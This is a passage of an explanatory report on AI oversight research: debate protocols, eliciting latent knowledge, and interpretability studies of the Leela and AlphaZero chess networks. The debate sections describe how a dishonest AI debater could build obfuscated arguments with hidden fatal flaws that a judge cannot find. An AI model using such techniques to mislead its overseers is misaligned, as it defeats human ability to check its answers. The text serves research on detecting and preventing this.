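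ARC plans to build its explanation while the network trains, recording each new piece of structure as it appears, because cryptography suggests that extracting everything from a finished network could be infeasible. This would capture a rule of thumb for go when the network learned it, but the inner model of the cleaning robot forms only after training, when the predictor is given the footage. ARC asks its estimators to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts, since a context could contain an arbitrary program that the explanation does not cover. The explanation may likewise not cover a model fitted to one night's footage, and someone would then have to monitor the inner training as well.

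The researcher who returned to ARC offers no guarantee for the extreme case, in which an AI builds another AI to do its work. The first AI will be as uncertain as its developers about whether the second is aligned, and ARC hopes to give the first AI the same techniques it gives human researchers.

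## Two debaters arguing over a game tree

The full proof that a move fails is usually too long for a person to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems choose which part of the proof a person looks at. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train both systems by self-play, the method that made AlphaZero, a program for go, chess and shogi, stronger than any human go player. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

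Go is the model for this kind of debate. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, but can ask another copy of the program for a countermove, then ask the first copy to answer it, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score.

### One path through the tree

In the tree with 30 moves a turn and three turns for each side, one debater, the claimant, says that move A keeps an advantage of at least v. Proving this in full would require checking 27,000 end positions. In a debate, the other debater, the challenger, picks the reply it thinks refutes A, the claimant answers with a move for the program, and they alternate until all six turns are played. The judge scores only the final position.

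If the claim is true, the claimant can answer every reply without letting the score fall below v. If it is false, the challenger can always find a reply that keeps the score below v. With perfect play, the final position therefore shows whether the claim is true. When the claim is that B is worth no more than v, its defender plays the opponent's replies, and checking the claim requires following one path instead of evaluating 900 end positions.

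A debate can also reveal things that the program never worked out. In the small tree with three moves, the program skipped two replies to B after finding one that scores 2. If a claimant says B is worth exactly 2, the challenger will examine the skipped replies and play one if it scores −40. The debate is about the move's value, and it gives the program's own reasons only if the debaters take their lines from its search record. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, which would make an intentional lie easy to discover, though not always to refute.

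A single path through the tree is weaker evidence when the debaters make mistakes. Suppose A is a bad move, but at each of the challenger's three turns only one of the 30 replies shows this. If the claimant plays perfectly, a challenger that finds the right reply nine times in ten will refute A with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If the debate lasts ten moves, five of them the challenger's, the probability falls to 59%. Repeating the debate helps if the mistakes are independent, but they may not be, because the debaters can be copies of one network and overlook the same reply.

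### What the complexity result claims

Computer scientists classify questions by the resources it takes to answer them. A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A question is in the class NP if a "yes" answer has a proof that a judge can check alone in polynomial time. For example, finding a factor of a large number may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed factor by division. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which side wins a game with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

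A single system that gives an answer with evidence takes the judge as far as NP. If H is the judge's verdict on a question q, the answer is "yes" when there is some evidence x for which H(q, x) is "yes". An opponent who can object adds a condition, because the judge must now accept x whatever objection y the opponent raises. With more turns the condition becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

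where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". This has the same form as the claim that a program searching a game tree has to establish. Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

Their example is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to a million and how many up to half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds Alice and Bob disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

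The result assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

Under the same assumption, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits a judge must read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose every end position in the six-turn tree is a win or a loss. Naming one of 30 moves takes five bits, so the judge reads 30 bits for the six moves and one for the result. Their lower bound is log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n inputs. For 729,000,000 end positions this is 29.4, so the judge must read at least 30 bits. Playing out the game therefore takes at most one bit more than the best possible debate.

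### Who scores the last position

The rules determine the score at the end of a game of go, but if a debate about chess stops after six moves, the judge has to decide which side is better in an unfinished game. The complexity result holds relative to the judge's verdicts, so if the judge misreads a position, optimal play can lead to the wrong answer.

The debaters also have a reason to steer towards positions that the judge misreads. Suppose the judge wrongly scores a random 1% of end positions in the challenger's favour, and the challenger makes the last move, choosing among 30 positions. The chance that the judge misreads at least one of them in the challenger's favour is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A judge who is 99% accurate on random positions may therefore be much less accurate in a debate.

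If only the program can score the final position, the original problem returns, because the judge has no way to check the score the claimant reports. A grandmaster might think the position is level, while the evaluation function scores it as a large advantage for White because of a pattern it learned from millions of games.

The debaters could play on to checkmate, where the rules settle the matter, but that may take too long. Irving and colleagues would let a debater admit ignorance if it can justify the admission. Alice might say that nobody can settle the game within 100 moves. She then plays to delay a loss while Bob tries to win quickly, and if he fails to win within 100 moves, her admission stands. Her admission is honest, but the judge still doesn't know whether the move was good.

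Christiano and colleagues argue that debate would not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge even if researchers overcame every other difficulty with it. As in the vault example, their reason is that training may find useful knowledge with less computation than any process that leaves people understanding it. In a game-playing program, this applies mainly to the evaluation function. The debaters can reduce a dispute about a move to a dispute about a position, but to defend the position's score they would have to break it down into steps a person can follow. Finding those steps might take more computation than training the network did, in which case debaters with the same computing budget could defend only the part of the score that people can come to understand. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to debate, and he considered the most severe to be those that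 remain even when debate works.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made a statement, so that the debater couldn't change its meaning partway through the debate. But a dishonest debater could often still construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

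They illustrate it with the unfactored number RSA-2048. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors other than itself, and offers a test that detects this and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which, at every further split, could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, though it cannot say which. Any step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest argument.

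Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate, since a judge might see that the test is much easier to verify than the absence of factors. They were more worried by the physics arguments, which they could not distinguish from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and then repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

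Judges cannot simply reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments can also take this form. The written-out part of one honest argument, less than half of the whole, had about 30 statements. At the argument's end points, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence to favour the honest side. An honest expert may also argue for an answer differently from how they reached it, because a layperson may not share their concepts or intuitions.

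The complexity result is much weaker if the honest debater has only polynomial time. In this case, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which is similar to NP except that the judge may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. Debate then loses most of its theoretical advantage over a single checkable proof.

The board game Chomp shows how this could happen in a game tree. Two players take turns picking a square of a rectangular chocolate bar and removing it along with everything above it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned bottom-left square loses. The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. If biting off only the top-right square doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply, and the first player could have started with that bite because every bite removes the top-right square anyway.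 The proof doesn't identify the winning bite, and nobody knows a fast way to find it on every large bar. A debater who correctly says that the first player wins could therefore lose the debate if it had to prove this by playing.

### Two protocols for limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that an honest debater with polynomial time can win even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. If the disputed computation is deterministic and takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debaters need on the order of T log T steps, and the judge needs on the order of S log T.

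The theorem requires the debaters to be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. For the claim about A, this would mean writing out the lines to all 27,000 end positions, although a person would judge only a fixed number of steps. Over ten turns, there would be 30⁵ = 24,300,000 end positions. A program might be able to write out all those lines after completing its search, but it would also need an argument that people could check for each score from its evaluation function. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI could judge is short.

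Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing everything out. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the last step, a human judges a small claim. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

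The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains little from obfuscation.

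The theorem guarantees that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average gain without using much more computation than the prover does, even if nobody can answer the subclaims. An honest prover can win against every estimator only if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

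The paper's example of a stable claim is that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would need to be seriously flawed to reverse the majority. If each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being flawed, the conclusion is certain to fail in the worst case, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Claims about game trees are much less stable. Move A keeps its advantage only if all 30 replies fail to refute it. If each of those 30 subclaims has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 30ε, which makes ρ equal to 30. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to save computation, compared with writing out the full argument, when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. Here the two are equal, even if the prover repeatedly splits the replies into two groups. The computation the estimator needs also includes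 a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 2⁹⁰ for 30 replies. The protocol could reject a sound move because the argument for it is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. This is a safe way to fail, but a chess player would often not get an answer.

The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate used competing provers because some of the best-known theorems about single provers fail when a computation can consult an oracle, which can represent human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols that need only one prover, even for these computations.

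### Tests with debaters who know more

These theorems don't show whether debate helps a fallible judge. Irving and colleagues tested this using a small network as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't.

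Later experiments used short stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not, or had seen only briefly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained to win through self-play. It also describes conflicting results from earlier work. Researchers who found a benefit in 2023 attributed the conflict to their use of longer debates, a judge who could not see the story at all, and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

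In all these tests, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues chose this set-up because they could not easily find systems that reasoned better than people. The set-up is only a partial test for a program that searches, because the judge can see the whole chessboard too. The judge lacks the result of the search, which a debater has to defend by giving more moves rather than by revealing another pixel.

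### Knowing everything the computation knows

Barnes and Christiano want a mechanism that lets people learn anything a model knows. They define "what the model knows" by referring to ascription universality, a strict standard that Christiano proposed in *Towards formalizing universality*. To meet it, a system that answers questions about a computation must be at least as well informed as the computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. For a chess program, the ascribed beliefs might even include beliefs about what a human player would do.

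Christiano expresses "better informed" through the trust of an outside observer. An answerer epistemically dominates a computation if, for any bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

Here E is the observer's expectation, E₁[X] is the answerer's estimate of X, and Φ is any suitably simple information about the beliefs of the answerer and the computation. Suppose the observer learns that the answerer gives White a 40% chance of winning, while the chess program's beliefs imply 70%. If the answerer dominates the program, the observer also estimates 40%.

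No fixed answerer can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the answerer's resources grow with the computation it has to match. A family of answerers is ascription universal if every computation has a corresponding answerer that dominates it. He suggests that a debate of n rounds between perfect debaters might dominate a fast computation with n − 1 alternations between "there is" and "for every". For a search of six turns, that would mean seven rounds. He did not expect practical versions of debate to be universal without further mechanisms.

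In one of Christiano's examples, a computation makes predictions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. One could reasonably ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this simulation, though it contains only atoms. A universal answerer has to recover those beliefs. It could search for hypotheses that connect patterns of atoms with people, and trust a hypothesis more if it explains further facts about those people. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than finding the physical model. He is more worried about opaque computations that "just work", a description that may fit a learned evaluation function well.

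A commenter objected that one cannot in general deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs, just as one cannot deduce its preferences. An interpreter would have to decide in advance how the agent is irrational, and so would partly prescribe its beliefs. Another asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano answered that he does not assume there is a fact about what a system believes. His definition covers every reasonable ascription, and adding arbitrary beliefs doesn't make a computation harder to dominate. The computations that are difficult to dominate are those whose work makes their beliefs accurate. This answers the second objection better than the first, since someone still has to decide which ascriptions are reasonable.

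A third objection was that the equation fails if X is a random number the observer has just thought of, because no answerer can know it. In his essay, Christiano accepts that a universal answerer must know every fact the observer knows. He considers this dependence on an observer a defect of the definition and hopes someone will find a better one.

Narrow elicitation demands much less. If a person asks how good B is, a narrow answer can be "no more than v", as long as the program has established this. A universal answerer would also have to answer questions about all 900 end positions behind that bound, and about whatever the evaluation function has picked up from them, even if the answers in English were very long. But it would not have to give the values of the two replies to B that the program skipped in the small tree, since it isn't reasonable to say the program knows them.

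Christiano's standard also doesn't require the answerer to volunteer anything, because it concerns what the answerer would say if asked. A universal answerer could tell a chess player that B is worth no more than v without mentioning the surprising sacrifice that refutes B. To get a complete answer, the player would have to ask what else the program found that might change their mind about B.

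## Two chess networks, Leela and AlphaZero

A program that records its search can supply the moves when debaters play out a line of chess. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an openly available chess engine, leaves no such record. It takes in a position, passes it once through its layers and outputs a probability for each legal move. In the full engine, these probabilities guide a Monte Carlo tree search, but the network also plays well alone. A bot that used a slightly smaller policy network and no search was rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

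Leela's developers trained the network on searches that an earlier version of the engine had run for each position in the training games. The network learned to predict what share of a search's simulations went to each move. If it gives a move 60%, it predicts that 60% of the simulations would go to that move. It is much like the camera forecaster, except that it predicts search results instead of video.

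### Future moves in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether this network does anything like the search it learned to predict. They tested for look-ahead, which is computation inside a network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. The network might instead rely on rules of thumb about the current position, such as scoring any move highly if it attacks two pieces at once.

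Leela is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It keeps a list of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token of text. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, each with 24 attention heads that copy information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the activations of those moves' squares.

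To find positions that rules of thumb would not solve, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a much smaller chess network could solve, and kept only those where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious and Leela gave at least half its probability to each of the player's moves. They had no reason to expect a network that misses the winning line to represent it internally. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The reported effects are weaker in the other 17%, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

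In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. In studies of Leela, each player's turn counts as one move, so g6 is the target of the first and second moves, and h4 is the target of the third.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, in a way that spoiled the winning move for Leela but barely changed the small network's output. They then patched one square at a time, copying its activations at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured the change in the log-odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's target at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square other than the altered one and the two targets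 lowered them by an average of 0.55. In the example, the network's score for the knight move depends heavily on what it has computed about h4, which the rook would not reach until two moves later.

The altered square matters most in early layers, the third move's target square in middle layers, and the first move's target square in late layers. We would expect this order if the network computes the rook's move and then uses it to score the knight's.

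Head 12 in layer 12 seems to carry much of this information. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each controlling how much information passes from one square to another. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single entry linking the third move's target to the first move's target. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. They also found 78 heads whose connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads may carry information about what the rook attacks from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 when they blocked the information that heads matching the moved piece's type carried away from the third move's target.

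A probe trained on the activations also identified the third move's target square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Together, the probing and patching results meet both parts of ARC's test, because something in the network tracks the future move and the output depends on it. A reporter that used this information could tell a player that the knight sacrifice works because the rook then gives mate on h4.

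The reporter could not yet explain why the network rejected another move. Jenner and colleagues studied one line in each puzzle and say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, a process one might call search.

### Longer lines and second lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies the same methods to later moves and to positions with two good options. Information about the fifth move affects Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, but the size of the effect varies widely. It is strong when, for example, the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the fifth move then goes to a different square. Head 12 in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move's target square. The head responds to similar patterns of squares at different points in the line, which suggests a general mechanism rather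 than a separate one for each move.

The evidence for a seventh move is weak. On about 2,200 longer puzzles, patching the seventh move's target had a small effect, and a probe for that target did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. A reporter should present the later moves with less confidence, as with a Monte Carlo search.

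To study alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how each line would continue. Only about 600 of roughly four million puzzles met all of Cruz's conditions. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore represents more than one line, and what it computes about each affects its choice of first move.

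But this result doesn't show that Leela works through a game tree. The two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that weakens one line will strengthen the other. Cruz also found that head 12 in layer 12 seems to carry information along each line separately, which fits a network that scores two lines side by side and compares them only at the output. A search would also have to consider several replies by the opponent to the same move, but the puzzles don't test this because each has one obvious reply. Cruz adds that the evidence can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

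### Solved in the middle layers and wrong at the end

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had left out because Leela gets them wrong. Leela's output stage normally reads only the last layer. Using a method called the logit lens, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the contributions of every layer after a chosen one and passed the result to the output stage, which gave them a set of move probabilities for each layer.

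These layer-by-layer policies played a tournament. Their Elo chess ratings were 351 for the input alone, 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The steady rise suggests that the lens reads something meaningful at each layer, but the low ratings suggest that most of the layers play poor chess.

The top-ranked move changes a lot between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the winning knight sacrifice led after layer 6 with 27%. A check that loses the queen led at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move led at layer 12 with 52%, before the sacrifice finished first with 88%. The leading move at an intermediate layer may therefore not be the network's final output.

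Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if Leela ranks the correct first move highest at some layer but not in its final output. They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess database and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela can finish the line after the first move is made.

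The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the right first moves are checks or captures. Leela's final choice is a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Some of the misses are surprisingly simple, since almost half of the solutions end in checkmate and about half of those are mates in two.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As before, patching the third move's target had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the same entry of head 12 lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of these puzzles, as it had in solved ones. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions and that something else overrides its result.

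That conclusion is stronger for the whole set than for any one puzzle. Middle layers tend to favour checks and captures, so a right move that is a check or capture could rank first for some layers without any look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether its ranking depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the entry in head 12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all 4,095 other entries. Cutting both the head 12 entry and the corresponding entry in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, or about 920 puzzles, which is roughly a sixth of the 5,597 puzzles in which they could test for look-ahead. This is a lower bound, because the information can take other routes.

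### A learned preference for safety

The override happens late in the network. In each layer, an attention step moves information between squares, then a feed-forward step processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the last feed-forward step displaces it. That step cannot gather new information from other squares, although it may act on what earlier steps brought in.

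Sandmann and colleagues think the cause is a prior, a tendency learned from ordinary games, in which giving up a piece is usually bad. To look for it, they used measures of concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. They calculated how much a layer's move probabilities would change a concept on average:

Δc = Σ p(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position now)],

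where the sum runs over the legal moves m, p(m) is the probability the layer gives to m, and c is the concept's value. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the override, they found directions in the network's activations that change how much weight the network gives each concept, then pushed the activations along them. They calculated the directions from ordinary positions, not puzzles. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of puzzles Leela solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same setting, Leela also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set.

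This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the intervention does more than undo an override. With it, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519 puzzles it gained were of this kind. Making the network less cautious helps on puzzles in general because so many of them have a winning sacrifice, but it also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had solved. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles penalize cautious play by design and that they have not worked out how the network implements its caution. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested causes in only one.

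Leela's training target would have favored the solutions to the forgotten puzzles had these positions come up in training, even though Leela learns to predict search rather than to solve puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the right move. Layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles. The positions probably never came up in training, and a tendency that suits ordinary games carried over to them.

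### Whether Leela knows the move it rejects

The seven features that Christiano and colleagues list give more support to "the network knows" than one might expect. Whether a sacrifice forces mate is a definite question with a plain meaning, and the look-ahead signal tracks the answer. The last feature requires the signal to improve the output on the input in question. The signal can meet this requirement even when Leela plays the wrong move, because the loss depends on all the probabilities and not only on the top move. In one forgotten mate in two, the signal improves the output, but not by enough to change the move. Leela gives the right move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the entry in head 12 reduces this to 1.0%. If the training target puts all its weight on the right move, the loss is −ln 0.058, about 2.8, with look-ahead intact and −ln 0.010, about 4.6, with the entry cut.

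One reason for doubt is Leela's second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

| Average result | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win, before the right move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Chance of a loss, before the right move | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Chance of a win, after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

In a forgotten puzzle, the value head rates a loss as more likely than a win. It predicts a win only after someone makes the right move and runs the network again on the new position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose. That comparison takes two more runs of the network, so Leela has not computed its result when it chooses a move.

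Before the right move is played, the value head's estimate already seems to include the winning line, but with little weight because Leela is unlikely to play it. Sandmann and colleagues multiplied each move's probability by the chance of winning after it and added up the results. The total was 23.0%, close to the value head's estimate of 21.6%. The right move contributes more than half of the 23.0%, even though its probability is only 16.9%.

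It is fair to say that the network has computed a winning line in many forgotten puzzles. Saying that it knows the line wins is harder to justify, because neither of its outputs indicates a win. A reporter that names the quiet move as Leela's best is therefore usually mistaken but honest, since the network does not clearly know of a better move. The reporter would be dishonest if it said that the network found nothing in the sacrifice.

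This case also shows a gap in the idea of a direct translator. If layer 13 ranks the sacrifice first and layer 14 ranks it lower, the translator has to specify which layer it is reporting. For the mate in two, it might answer that Leela would play the quiet move, but that earlier layers ranked a sacrifice first and represented the follow-up before the last layer ranked it lower. It should not describe the remaining 5.8% as the chance that the sacrifice is best, because that number is a forecast of the sacrifice's share of simulations.

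A complete answer has to mention the sacrifice, because a player who hears about it can verify a mate in two on the board and will then change their mind. But a reporter that mentioned every move ranked first at some layer would be useless. In the solved puzzle with the knight sacrifice, it would have recommended the check that loses the queen. The network also plays far better from its final output than from layer 13, so the last layer must usually be right when it changes the move.

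A reporter could filter these moves with the value head, mentioning an earlier favourite only if the value head gives a higher chance of winning after it than after the final choice. This would pick out the right move in nearly all forgotten puzzles and would need only two extra runs for each favourite checked. But the 97.0% figure comes entirely from puzzles in which Leela chose wrongly, so it does not measure how often such a reporter would raise false alarms in ordinary games. The two extra runs also amount to a very short search, and Christiano warned against crediting a system with knowledge when the method of extracting it does the difficult computation. Here that computation is modest, because the middle layers have already narrowed some 30 legal moves to a few.

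The full engine routinely performs this check. With enough search, it finds the right move in forgotten puzzles, but the search takes longer because the last layer gives that move a low probability. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search faster.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves and scores positions. The search record can show the predicted line of play, but not why the network gives the final position a high score.

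*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, looks for human concepts inside that network. The researchers took Stockfish 8's measures of such things as material, king safety, threats and mobility, and trained linear probes to recover them from AlphaZero's activations. A linear probe estimates a concept as

c ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are activations and training finds the weights w and the constant b. If the probe also works on new positions, the concept is present in a form that a simple weighted sum can read. By repeating this for each layer and for versions of the network saved during training, the researchers could see where each concept appears and when AlphaZero learned it.

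The researchers could reliably reconstruct many human concepts, and these developed very consistently when AlphaZero was retrained from scratch. They also described the network's overall score in terms of these concepts and tracked how each concept's weight changed during training. A reporter could use such a description to say, for example, that the score is high mainly because the enemy king is exposed.

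These results are weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than those from probing for Leela's future moves. Stockfish calculates its concepts from the current board, which AlphaZero receives as input, so a probe might succeed largely because the network stores the board in a convenient form. The probe also recovers Stockfish's version of the concept. "King safety" in Stockfish 8 combines the number and type of attacking pieces, the shelter around the king and several other terms, and a grandmaster might use the same words for a different judgement.

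Even perfect probes may miss much of what makes the network strong. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another chess transformer, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. The paper's methods could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for the network's superior play. The deeper layers may have replaced these concepts with unfamiliar ones, or may hold them in a form the methods could not read. In either case, a reporter trained only on familiar concepts could report less about the layers closest to the move.

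### Concepts without words

Someone has to think of king safety before they can build a probe for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started with the network instead. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Their method looks for directions in AlphaZero's activations using contrast pairs, examples that differ in whether the concept is present. In its simplest form, such a method looks for a direction v that satisfies

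v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for every pair, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations with and without the concept, and v · z measures how far z points along v. Any v that meets these conditions is a candidate concept, whether or not anyone has a name for it. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes finding the directions by convex optimisation, a class of problems in which a solution that no small change can improve is the best solution overall. The journal's summary, which Bownds (2025), in *An example of AI representing concepts outside the current sphere of human*, reproduces, adds that the researchers did not need to know in advance what the knowledge was or where to start.

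This is relevant to eliciting latent knowledge because people do not have to label examples of the concept, so a reporter has no human labels to imitate. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the study to an argument by the researcher Collin Burns, who expects such unsupervised methods to keep working on systems that surpass humans. The post presents this as an approach to the average case, whereas ARC works on the worst case.

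The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them through examples. They found positions where a concept was present and showed the four grandmasters how AlphaZero played them. The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post about the study. All four improved at solving such positions.

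Four players are too few to support a general claim. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one out of 16 such studies. The scores could also have risen because practice got the players used to AlphaZero's style. The study is more convincing as an example of what is possible, since these players are among the strongest in the world and still had something to learn from the network.

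It also suggests how an AI could give a complete answer when people lack the words for it. In the party example, the AI would have had to teach people about viruses. Here, people learned from a set of positions with AlphaZero's moves. One can judge such an answer by whether they choose better moves in new positions, even if neither they nor the AI can put the concept into a sentence.

Teaching by example has the same weakness as training a reporter on human answers. A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's moves may learn a rule that fits all the examples but is not the one the network uses. More varied examples make this less likely. Testing positions where the two rules lead to different moves could reveal the mismatch, but someone has to think of the second rule before designing the test.

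The researchers also looked specifically for concepts that people could learn, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. A report based on the method would leave out anything people could not learn. An honest reporter could still mention a concept that it cannot teach. It might tell a player that an unnamed pattern accounts for much of White's advantage and show where else the pattern occurs. The player would then know that the score depends on something they do not understand and could decide how far to trust the score.

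## Sokoban agents whose plans can be read

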